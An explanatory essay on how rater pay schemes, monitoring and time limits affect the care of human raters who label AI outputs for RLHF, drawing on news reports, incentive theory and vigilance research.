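# How pay affects the care of human raters who check AI outputs

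## Who rates AI outputs and how they are paid

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge what those models produce. A rater may read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, score an answer against a checklist, or check it for false statements. The companies use these judgments to train and test their models. The best-known training method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer.

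Much depends on how carefully raters read. The work is repetitive and can last for hours. It often passes through contractors and subcontractors, so the developer may have no contact with the raters. Pay is one of the few things companies can still set from a distance. They can pay raters per item, per hour or for correct answers, and each method rewards different behaviour.

### From one label to a trained model

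In a Guardian report, *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, Varsha Bansal (2025) described a rater's routine at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google. The rater sees two sample responses to a prompt, which is either a real user's question or an artificial one. The rater then chooses the response that better fits the guidelines and marks any breaches. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

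In RLHF, the developer uses the label, along with many others, to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers to prompts. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The usual formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. The developer then has the main model write many new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human reads most of those answers, so if the raters had a bad habit while labelling, the reward model can reproduce it whenever it scores an answer.

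Suppose one answer is short and correct, while the other is long, fluent and wrong about a date. A careful rater looks up the date, but a rater in a hurry picks the long answer because it looks thorough. One such label in a large collection has almost no effect, so the harm depends on how common these labels are and whether they favor the same kind of answer. As an invented example, say careful raters would choose the short answer 60% of the time on pairs like this one, since they disagree about how much the date matters, and a fifth of all labels come from people who aren't reading. If those people choose at random, the short answer still wins 58% of the time, and collecting more labels makes up for the weaker signal. If they always pick the longer answer, the short one wins only 48% of the time. The reward model will then tend to score the wrong answer higher, and collecting more labels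 of the same sort won't help.

Disagreement between raters is a poor guide to who is being careless. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and chose people who did well on a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. At the 72.6% rate, a rater who tossed a coin on half of the pairs of outputs would still match a careful colleague about 61% of the time. Over twenty pairs, that is about two fewer agreements, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

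Google disputes that its raters' work is used this way. It told Bansal that the ratings help measure how well its systems are working and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". By that account, a careless rating at GlobalLogic makes a measurement less accurate but doesn't affect the training signal. It could still do harm indirectly if Google relies on the measurement to decide what to fix.

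### Choosing, grading and finding errors

Choosing the better of two answers was a common task in early RLHF. In *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge with New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) reported growing worry in the industry that training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write one.

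Grading AI outputs against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that a good answer must meet, is now a job in its own right. Fortune (2026) reported that contractors at Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to produce training data, use rubrics to grade how well a model drafts a legal brief or writes a financial memo. Dzieza found that the work around each rubric is divided among several people. One person writes it, another grades it, others use it to grade a chatbot's answers, and somebody else writes the "golden output", or ideal answer.

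Some raters look for errors in a single answer, image or video and have to say what is wrong with it. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes two people who did this work. Darius Osborne reviewed AI-generated videos for Meta and marked visual artifacts and surreal-looking mistakes. Khaleda Khan, at xAI, traced how the chatbot Grok had arrived at its answers and corrected answers that contained made-up facts.

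Real jobs mix these tasks. The GlobalLogic rater who chose between two responses also had to judge whether each was true and whether it cited accurate sources. The tasks are still worth separating because they differ in how well anyone can tell afterwards whether the rater did them properly. A supervisor can plant a false date in an answer and see whether the rater marks it. Checking the rater's work is nearly as easy for a criterion such as "states the filing deadline", but harder for "has a suitable tone". When the rater chooses between two decent answers, there may be no correct label to check the choice against.

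### What each kind of pay rewards

Pay per task is a fixed sum for each item a rater completes, whatever its quality. It is usual on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India, told the Reuters Institute that her data work for Invisible Technologies was also "commission based", so that more tasks meant more money. Pay for time is a fixed sum for each minute or hour. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that workers on microtask platforms have to find their own tasks and earn nothing while they look, whereas outsourcing firms often pay by the hour and supply the tasks. Outcome-based pay depends on a measured result, which for a rater would be how accurately they check.

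Task-based pay rewards raters for completing tasks, not for doing them well, so raters who take extra time to be careful earn less per hour. In *Nano* (2022), a paper on steering language models with human feedback, Mechanical Turk workers earned $0.02 per label, which the researchers put at about $9.60 an hour. That works out to 480 labels an hour, or one every seven and a half seconds. A worker who spent fifteen seconds on each label, in order to read everything twice, would have made $4.80 an hour, while one who clicked every four seconds would have made $18.

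Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work, and a worker whose approval rate falls loses access to other jobs. *Nano* required an approval rate of at least 90%, and *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a threshold of 97%. But someone has to notice bad work before rejecting it. The 2022 project paid per task, and its researchers used a script to estimate each worker's hourly earnings, then manually added a bonus if the figure fell below $15. This reduced the penalty for working slowly but did not reward accuracy.

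Anthropic saw task-based pay encourage speed in its early RLHF work. About half of the roughly thirty raters it relied on most came from Mechanical Turk and were paid by the task, while the other half came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Mechanical Turk group usually supplied 80–85% of these raters' weekly comparisons, four to nearly six times as many as the Upwork group. Anthropic's researchers explained that the Mechanical Turk workers tended to take on more work and that their pay "incentivized quicker conversations". How much each factor contributed is unknown, and volume alone doesn't show that the quicker labels were worse.

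Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but it also removes any financial reason to concentrate, since an hour of skimming earns as much as an hour of reading. Employers tend to respond with time limits, and a strict enough limit turns hourly pay back into pay per task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a study of American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. In it, a rater at Telus, another of Google's suppliers, explained that a worker might have five minutes to review a long YouTube video and would be paid for only five even if the review took ten.

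Outcome-based pay requires a way to measure the quality of a rater's work. The standard tool is the gold question, an item whose answer the employer already knows, mixed into the work to test the rater. If the rater then sees the right answer or a score, the question is called visible gold, and it can teach as well as test. Researchers have long used known answers to decide whom to hire. The *Nano* team picked its workers by their results on known examples. In the project that topped up wages to $15 an hour, one of the researchers labelled 17 items as a stand-in for the truth and dropped workers whose answers differed too much from those labels. Paying by the result seems to be rare among today's raters. The nearest case in the union's study is a project on the platform Outlier that paid workers for making an AI model misbehave, rather than for rating accurately. They had two hours and were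 paid nothing if they failed.

### Vigilance decrement and rater drift

Raters can also get worse without anyone giving them a reason to hurry. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets as a monitoring session goes on. For example, a rater checking citations might catch nine in ten false ones during the first half hour but seven in ten during the third hour, even though their idea of a false citation has not changed.

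Rater drift is a change in a rater's accuracy or standards over days, weeks or months. For example, a well-rested rater might accept a vague citation in June that they would have failed in March. Rest can restore attention, but there is no reason to expect it to restore an earlier standard. Drift can also be an improvement, if practice makes the rater sharper. Comparing the first hours of sessions months apart tests for drift, while comparing the first and third hours of the same session tests for a vigilance decrement. Comparing a fresh morning in March with a tired afternoon in June measures a mixture of the two.

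A change in the rules can also be mistaken for drift. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, told Bansal that responses that were not acceptable in 2024 had become "perfectly permissible" in 2025. Under the newer guidelines, a model could repeat a slur the user had typed but could not introduce one. (Google says its hate speech policies have not changed.) A rater who follows such instructions faithfully will produce different labels from one year to the next, and this will look just like a slipping standard unless someone has recorded which rules applied when.

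### Pay and supervision in 2025 and 2026

Researchers on the 2022 papers used few raters and could contact them directly. OpenAI answered its contractors' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic talked with its main group of raters daily on Slack. By contrast, GlobalLogic's team of more specialised "super raters" grew from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000, and Mercor says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Mercor's managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and workers who find out which company it is are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues.

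Ordinary rating work in the United States pays in the teens to low twenties of dollars an hour. The 160 data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed between April and July 2025 reported a median of $15. The organisers recruited them through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints are probably over-represented, but other reports give similar figures. Workers told Bansal that GlobalLogic's wages started at $16 for generalists and $21 for super raters. Full-time super raters had at first earned $28–32, and later recruits hired through outside contractors got $18–22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. This is consistent with the estimate in The Nation (2025) that subcontracted staff earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

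Professionals are offered much higher rates. Mercor's listings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts in January 2026, with a claimed average of $86, Fortune reported. In October, *Humans in the machine* (Tara Milutis, 2026) still reported rates of $150 and above. A high hourly rate does not guarantee many paid hours, however. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day in total, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (Lora Kelley, 2026). That is roughly $133 each, or about an hour and a half of paid work a day if the January average still held. Alex Bitter (2026) reported in Business Insider that one worker Uber had recruited for an AI training project at $150 an hour never received any hours.

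Pay rates can also fall in the middle of a job. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project on which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to a new project at $16. Workers told Dzieza that the work was the same. Nearly every Mercor worker he interviewed said that demands rose while time allowances and pay fell. Dzieza attributes this to how developers buy data. A developer buys a batch, pauses to see how it affects the model, and returns with changed instructions. The tasks then take longer than the vendor estimated in its quote, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

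Time limits affect the quality of checking most directly. About six months into the job, one GlobalLogic rater had her timer cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes longer. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was told at the outset that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone more senior for this reason, which may well be the careful choice. In December 2024, Google restricted skipping when it told contractors on Gemini that raters could no longer skip a prompt because they lacked the expertise. Raters instead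 had to rate the parts they understood and add a note.

Monitoring puts pressure on contractors to meet time limits. Mercor contractors install Insightful, a program that tracks their working time to the second, and the company may deduct time that the program labels unproductive. Vendors say they need it to count hours properly and to stop people from using AI to do the work. One contractor, Chris, switched it off while he read instructions, and when he ran over the target time, he stopped the clock and kept working for free. Some of his careful work was therefore unpaid and unrecorded, and a manager looking at the log would conclude that the target was about right. Another contractor, who wrote requests that a model would fail, saw her target drop from eight hours to three and a half. She turned the program off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to reword her request so that they couldn't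 answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

Raters also put in unpaid hours. Two-thirds of the respondents to the union's survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time, 26% said their training was unpaid, and 53% said their qualification tests were unpaid. A rater who earns the median wage of $15 an hour for the median 29 paid hours a week makes less than $12 an hour if they also work eight unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, which estimated that about 34% of their time on platforms was unpaid.

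Scarce work also gives hourly raters a reason to rush, which hourly pay alone would not. On one Mercor project, tasks arrived in bursts in a shared pool, and workers went as fast as they could while watching a bar on the screen fall towards zero. In those conditions, a rater who spends longer on one item loses the next to someone faster.

Vendors check the results mostly by having other workers review them. At GlobalLogic, a second rater gets the same case, and if the two disagree, they meet to settle on an answer. One rater told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into giving way. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer with none had marked their work down, and that managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing. This kind of review rewards agreement with other raters. Agreement may go along with accuracy, and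 on a subjective question there may be little else to judge by, but rewarding it can also teach raters to guess what a colleague will say.

The most severe penalty is losing the work. Managers at Mercor threatened to drop people who were too slow, and Chris saw colleagues admit on Slack to taking longer than the target, then saw that they were gone the next day. Workers on the platform run by Surge AI, a competitor, may log in to find no tasks and no explanation. According to an account summarised by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responds to such complaints by saying that this is project work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many of the people complaining had expected a full-time job.

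Removing raters could work like outcome-based pay if accuracy decided who stayed. Some employers measure accuracy. Telus scores its raters on quality-control tasks every week, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported having to reach 97% accuracy with guidance documents that did not cover the range of answers they had to rate. But speed counts too, and only 14% of the survey's respondents said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. Of the 31% who had been suspended, several told interviewers they never learned what they had done wrong.

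## What theories of motivation predict for a paid checker

Dropping the raters who score worst should make the others more careful, but only if they want to keep the job and expect carelessness to be noticed. Every way of paying raters depends on assumptions like these about what makes people careful. Four theories from economics and psychology apply here. In the principal-agent model, people put effort into whatever is measured and rewarded. In the multitask model, they also take that effort away from work that nobody measures. Under self-determination theory, which comes from psychology, payment can weaken a person's own reasons for working well. Under efficiency-wage theory, people work hard because their job is worth keeping and they might lose it.

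The theories differ most over bonuses for accuracy. Depending on which is right, a small bonus for catching errors could make a rater more careful, more careful only about the errors that count towards the bonus, or less careful.

### Paying for a measured result

In a principal-agent model, one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to do some work but can't see how hard the agent tries. The agent chooses the level of effort that maximizes pay minus the time and trouble the effort takes. An employer who wants attention therefore has to tie pay to a result that attention makes more likely.

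Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, write the agent's pay as β + αx. Here β is a fixed sum, x is a measure of the agent's effort that includes some random error, and α is the commission on each unit of x. When there is only one task, the best commission is

α = B′ / (1 + r × C″ × σ²)

B′ is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, C″ is how fast extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measure. If the measure is perfect, the denominator is 1 and the agent should receive the full value of the extra effort. As the error grows, more of the agent's pay depends on luck. The employer then has to compensate the agent for the risk, so a weaker commission makes more sense. For a rater, luck affects which gold questions turn up and how many guesses happen to be right.

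The standard model assumes that agents know how their pay depends on their work. Workers on Mechanical Turk often don't know this, because an employer there can reject work without having said what would be acceptable. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) therefore adds to the model the worker's beliefs about how good the work must be to earn the payment. In this revised model, a flat fee can draw more effort from a worker who fears rejection than from one who doesn't.

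### What an accuracy bonus would cost

The reward for careful checking may have to be as large as the pay for the item itself. In a hypothetical example, a rater earns $0.50 per comparison, and their time is worth $15 an hour, or $0.25 a minute. Careful checking takes two minutes longer than skimming, so it costs the rater $0.50 per comparison. If skimming takes two minutes, a rater who skims makes $15 an hour and one who checks carefully makes $7.50.

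The employer now hides gold questions among the comparisons, making up 5% of the total, and offers a bonus for each one the rater gets right. Careful raters get 90% of them right and skimmers 65%. Taking care over an item raises the chance of earning a bonus on it by 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 percentage points. For that small increase to be worth $0.50, the bonus must be at least

0.50 / (0.05 × 0.25) = $40

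Over 800 items, 40 of them gold, a careful rater would expect to get 36 gold questions right and collect $1,440, while a skimmer would expect to get 26 right and collect $1,040. Most of the money therefore rewards answers the rater would have got right by skimming, and the employer spends $1,440 for care that costs the rater $400.

The employer can spend much less by pooling the test and paying a single bonus to anyone who gets at least 32 of the 40 gold questions right. If each answer is an independent draw, a careful rater passes about 98.5% of the time and a skimmer about 3%. Care raises the chance of the bonus by roughly 95 percentage points, so a bonus of about $420 ($400 / 0.954), or $0.53 an item, is enough. The saving comes from the skimmers, who now almost never collect the bonus. A careful rater makes slightly more than $15 an hour, including the bonus.

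These calculations assume that every gold question has an agreed answer, that raters know their odds and trust the employer to pay, and that raters choose how careful to be. Attention may fade over a session regardless of pay. The calculations also compare only care on every item with care on none. A rater who was careful on about four items in five would still pass 86% of the time and would be better off, after accounting for the value of their time, than one who was careful on every item.

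The other assumptions that matter most are that raters can't recognise gold questions and that they care only about money. A rater who could recognise the gold questions would spend $20 worth of extra time on those 40 items, skim the other 760 and almost always collect the $420.

### Effort that nobody measures

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, a worker divides attention among several activities, only some of which the employer can measure. The burden on the worker depends on the total attention given, and attending to one activity makes it harder to attend to the others. A commission on the measured activities therefore draws effort away from the rest.

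When one activity is measured and another is not, the numerator of the formula for the best commission changes from B₁ to B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured activities. C₁₂ is how much effort on one activity makes effort on the other more burdensome, and C₂₂ is how fast effort on the unmeasured activity becomes more burdensome. The commission should be smaller when the unmeasured activity is more valuable and when the two activities compete more for the worker's attention.

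Holmstrom and Milgrom give the extreme case of a building contractor whose work is worthless without attention to detail, which nobody can measure. The best contract then pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time, even though lateness is easy to measure. This result depends on a more generous view of workers than the simple model needs. It assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a commission, and will divide it as the employer asks if no part pays more than another.

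*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes a 1969 memory experiment that is consistent with attention moving in this way. Daniel Kahneman and W. Scott Peavler read people a list pairing numbers with nouns, then asked for the noun that went with each number. Correct answers earned 5 cents for some nouns and 1 cent for others. People remembered 55% of the 5-cent nouns and 18% of the 1-cent nouns. There was no list on which every noun paid the same, so it is hard to know how much of the gap came from neglecting the 1-cent nouns.

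Pay per task rewards volume, so the model predicts that raters will complete more comparisons and read each one less closely. A gold bonus rewards accuracy only on the kinds of question that have a known answer. If those are mostly about dates and citations, raters have a reason to focus on these and give less attention to tone or usefulness. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else with weaker ones. An AI company could pay fact-checkers partly by accuracy and pay other raters by the hour to choose between answers, whereas the GlobalLogic raters had to do both jobs.

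The standard case for pay per task comes from Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), which studied Safelite Glass, an American company that moved its car-window installers from hourly wages to about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted. Installers who earned too little this way still received roughly their old wage, about $11 an hour. Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months, and many had worked under both systems.

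After adjusting for season and year, output per worker was 36% higher under pay per task. When Lazear compared the same people before and after the switch, the gain was 20%, which he attributed to the incentive. Much of the rest came from changes in who worked there. A given worker's pay rose by 9.6%, about half as much as their output. In the published version, Lazear (2000) reported an overall gain of 44% and a rise in profits.

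Installers could have worked faster by fitting the glass badly, but a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon afterwards, and Safelite knew who had installed it. Safelite could make the installer buy the replacement glass and refit it unpaid before taking another paid job. Under another Safelite system, a randomly chosen worker from the same shop did the repair unpaid. That worker knew who was to blame, and colleagues pressed installers who caused too many repairs to improve or resign. Lazear thought the case for pay per task was especially strong at Safelite, because output was easy to count and the company could trace defects.

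A careless preference label is rarely traced to the person who made it. If the chatbot later favours long, wrong answers, nobody can tell which rater was responsible. Gold questions make some mistakes traceable, but in the example above they cover only one item in twenty. When mistakes can't be traced, a 20% rise in output could mean that raters are working harder or that they are reading less.

Lazear also found that Safelite became better at keeping its most productive installers relative to the others, as expected when pay rises with output. Pay per task should likewise attract and keep the fastest raters. Some of them will read both quickly and accurately, but an employer who only counts completed items can't tell them from raters who skim.

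### When payment replaces pride

The $420 bonus calculation assumes a rater who cares only about money. Many people also want to get things right. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory concerns this kind of intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do a task for its own sake. They argue that it depends partly on autonomy, the sense of acting by choice. A reward designed to control someone's behaviour can weaken both that sense and the person's own interest in the task, an effect economists call crowding out.

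In the earlier example, suppose a rater takes enough pride in their work to give up $0.60 worth of time per item for it. Checking carefully takes only $0.50 worth of time, so they do it without a bonus. The employer then offers $200 for getting 32 of the 40 gold questions right, which makes care worth about $0.24 more per item. If the bonus turns the work into something the rater does for money, and their pride falls to $0.20, care is worth about $0.44 in all. That is less than the value of the time it takes, so they start skimming. A $420 bonus would have kept them careful despite the loss of pride.

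In a 2000 study described by Ho and colleagues, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave college students fifty questions from IQ tests and paid some of them for correct answers. Students offered a large enough bonus did better than those offered none, but students offered a very small bonus did worse. Crowding out is one explanation, though Ho and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about it.

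Self-determination researchers distinguish between rewards for taking part, for finishing a task and for reaching a standard. Hourly pay for raters is closest to a reward for taking part, pay per task rewards finishing, and an accuracy bonus rewards reaching a standard. A reward can only crowd out interest that a rater already has, so it may do less harm to someone on their ninetieth comparison of the day than to a lawyer grading an AI's legal brief. Shaw and Gupta (2015), in *Let the evidence speak again!*, reject the broader idea that pay crowds out interest, arguing from earlier reviews that financial incentives don't appear to harm intrinsic motivation.

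Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) ran a closer test on Mechanical Turk, reported in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*. Earlier studies had found that higher pay made crowdworkers more willing to accept a task, or quicker to do it, but didn't improve their work. This study varied both the pay and the meaning of the task, telling some workers that it would help others. The meaningful framing improved the quality of the work. Pay and meaning also reinforced each other, which is the opposite of crowding out. A company might therefore get better checking by telling raters what their labels are for, which Mercor's contractors often can't find out.

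### A job worth keeping

Efficiency wages are wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. They give workers a reason to avoid being fired, so the employer doesn't have to measure every piece of work as long as poor work carries a real chance of dismissal. High pay gives no extra reason for care if workers can't be fired, and the threat of dismissal gives none if they can easily find an equally good job.

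The gold test from the earlier example can be used to threaten dismissal as well as to award a prize. If a rater who gets fewer than 32 gold questions right is dropped, care is worthwhile when keeping the job is worth at least $420. If the job, done carefully, pays $2 an hour more than the rater could get elsewhere, the rater must expect at least 210 more hours of work. That is about seven weeks at 29 paid hours a week, the median in the union's survey of American data workers. The threat is much weaker for a rater whose project could close tomorrow.

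In Lazear's similar model of hourly pay, the employer sets a minimum output and dismisses workers who consistently fall below it. He shows that if all workers were alike, the right wage and minimum would produce as much effort as an ideal system of pay per task. Because workers differ but face the same minimum, the ablest do just enough to meet it. If the same holds for raters, even a well-designed threat of dismissal would raise their accuracy only to the required level.

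The threat also has to depend on accuracy. On Mechanical Turk, the risk of rejection can depend on accuracy even with a flat fee, if the employer checks the answers. But if a vendor mainly drops people for being slow, as Mercor's managers threatened to do, better pay gives raters a stronger reason to hurry.

### Incentives in pooled studies

Jenkins, Mitra and colleagues (1998), in *Are financial incentives related to performance?*, combined 47 results from 39 studies. They found a correlation of 0.34 between financial incentives and how much work people did, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They found no relation between incentives and how well people did the work.

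That contrast seems to support the multitask model, but the finding of no effect could have another explanation. Paying for volume may lower quality while paying for quality raises it, so a review that mixed the two could find no effect on average. For raters, the useful comparison is between a bonus for speed and a bonus for accuracy on the same task.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 samples with 212,468 participants. It used incentives and intrinsic motivation, meaning people's own interest in the work, together to predict performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, with a weight of 0.35 compared with 0.06, but incentives were the better predictor of quantity, at 0.33 compared with 0.24.

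Cerasoli and colleagues took their figures on incentives from the earlier review by Jenkins and colleagues, so their findings support that review less than they appear to. Their own data concern intrinsic motivation, and about 93% of the participants came from studies in schools. The results are also correlations, and people may enjoy tasks because they are good at them.

They also reported a form of crowding out. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.30 when rewards depended directly on performance and 0.45 when they depended on it less directly, though the second figure comes from only eight samples. Without incentives, the correlation was 0.27. Intrinsic motivation therefore predicted performance about as well with direct rewards as without any incentives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that direct rewards make it matter less.

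Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, reached a different result on quality. They pooled 116 studies of incentives for individuals and 30 of incentives for teams, with 31,861 participants in all. Individual incentives raised performance by 0.39 standard deviations on measures of quality and 0.28 on measures of quantity. These correspond to correlations of roughly 0.19 and 0.14, assuming paid and unpaid groups of equal size. The estimate for quantity is less than half that of Jenkins and colleagues, while the one for quality is clearly above zero. The effect was smaller for simpler tasks, at 0.19 standard deviations.

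A later review, *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), casts more doubt on incentives of every kind. It collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily than dull ones. Small, imprecise studies need large effects to look convincing, so if the least precise studies report the largest effects, this suggests that similar studies with weaker results went unreported. After the correction, the average effect was close to zero in field experiments and a correlation of 0.07 in laboratory experiments (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14).

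These experiments covered outcomes as different as school grades, blood donations and games, so an average near zero doesn't rule out a large effect in a particular job. Safelite's installers had countable output and depended on the new rates for their living. But given the review, it isn't safe to predict that a bonus will work on the assumption that bonuses usually do.

Camerer and Hogarth's older review is more helpful about which tasks money affects. They compared 74 experiments with no, low or high performance pay, and most often found no change in average performance. They called their review informal and chose many of the studies because they happened to know them. Condly et al. (2003) warn that counting results for and against, as Camerer and Hogarth did, can mislead because it ignores the size of each effect. The individual experiments are still informative.

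Money helped most often when it made people try harder and the extra effort improved the result. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive. In one experiment, people had to remember 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company's controls. Those who earned 10 cents per correct answer, with a bonus for the top five, worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8. But when they only had to pick out the checks from a longer list, the scores were nearly the same, at 16.3 and 15.8. Noticing that an AI answer has left something out is probably more like recall, and choosing between two answers is probably more like picking from a list. If so, the same bonus could help raters notice omissions but barely affect how well they choose between answers.

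Extra effort sometimes made performance worse. Hal Arkes and colleagues asked people to predict from grades which students had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to trust their own judgement instead, and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the harmful effects they listed to prove controversial. But a rater who can earn a bonus could make the same mistake by overruling a sound guideline.

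### What each account predicts

For raters, the four accounts lead to different predictions:

- If effort follows the measured reward, a bonus for accuracy improves checking when more effort gives better answers and the bonus covers the cost of that effort. A bonus that is too small changes nothing, and neither does a higher flat rate that raters are certain to receive.
- If effort leaves what nobody measures, pay per task produces more labels but less accurate ones, unless mistakes can be traced to the rater. A bonus for gold questions improves work on similar items and worsens it on the rest.
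- If payment crowds out a rater's own reasons for care, a small accuracy bonus does more harm than none. The harm is greatest among raters who found the work interesting, and it continues after the bonus ends.
- If a job worth keeping sustains effort, higher pay improves accuracy only where poor checking could cost raters the job. Their care declines when they expect the work to end soon anyway.

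## Laboratory attention tasks with money at stake

A bonus for accuracy is useful only if raters can still concentrate, and money may not stop the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection over a session. If a bonus raises a rater's accuracy by the same amount all day, the third hour will still be worse than the first, and the employer will also need breaks or shorter shifts. If the bonus slows the decline, it helps most late in a session.

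Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, when British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer move in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Over two hours, their detection rate fell steeply for the first thirty minutes, then more slowly. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

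### Boredom, depletion and opportunity cost

Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, treat this question as a central problem for the field after more than 75 years of work. Three explanations are most relevant to pay.

The first explanation is boredom. A monotonous task takes little thought, so people do it mechanically and start thinking about something else. In support of this, people report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, and some experiments have found that people perform better when the task is more varied or engaging.

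The depletion account holds that concentrating uses up a limited supply of mental resources that only rest can restore. As it predicts, harder tasks often produce steeper declines in performance, and people say they feel stressed and tired afterwards. But easier tasks sometimes produce the steeper decline, which is one reason Esterman and Rothlein doubt a strict version of the theory in *Models of sustained attention* (2019).

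According to the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing the task, not necessarily consciously, against other uses of their attention, such as daydreaming or planning dinner. When the task no longer seems worth it, their attention moves elsewhere, even though no mental resource has run out.

Researchers can use rewards to help tell these explanations apart if they measure both the level of performance and how fast it falls. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) explains why. If mental resources run down, a reward can persuade people to put more of what they have into the task. That raises the level of performance but can't restore the resources, so performance should fall at least as fast as before. If people are choosing where to direct their attention, a large enough reward could keep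 it on the task throughout. Boredom is harder to test this way because a reward should make a dull task more engaging, but the theory doesn't include a prediction of how long the effect will last.

### Measuring detection with d′

When people catch fewer targets, they may have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may have become more reluctant to report one when in doubt. Psychologists measure the first of these with d′ ("d prime"):

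d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that a person reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that they report. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who reports targets and non-targets at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

For example, a rater who marks 90% of false citations and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. By the third hour, they mark only 70% of the false ones. If they still mark 10% of the sound ones, their d′ has fallen to 1.81. If they now mark only 2% of the sound ones, their d′ is about 2.58, which means they can still tell the two apart as well as before but need stronger evidence before they mark one.

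Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes explains the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe two studies from that year. One found that people grew more reluctant to report a signal, and the other found that they became less sensitive to it. The difference matters for pay because an employer can make people less reluctant just by charging them more for a miss than for a false alarm.

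### Small losses and one large loss

Michael Esterman and colleagues first tested rewards in a 2014 experiment with four groups. One group got no reward, and for another, the length of the task depended on how well people did. A third earned money for accuracy, and a fourth earned money and occasionally saw a running total. All three rewarded groups were more accurate and had steadier reaction times than the unrewarded group. But every group got worse over the session, and the researchers could not detect a difference in how quickly they declined.

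With about 18 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If reward had slowed the decline by half a standard deviation, comparing the unrewarded group with all the rewarded ones would have detected it less than half the time.

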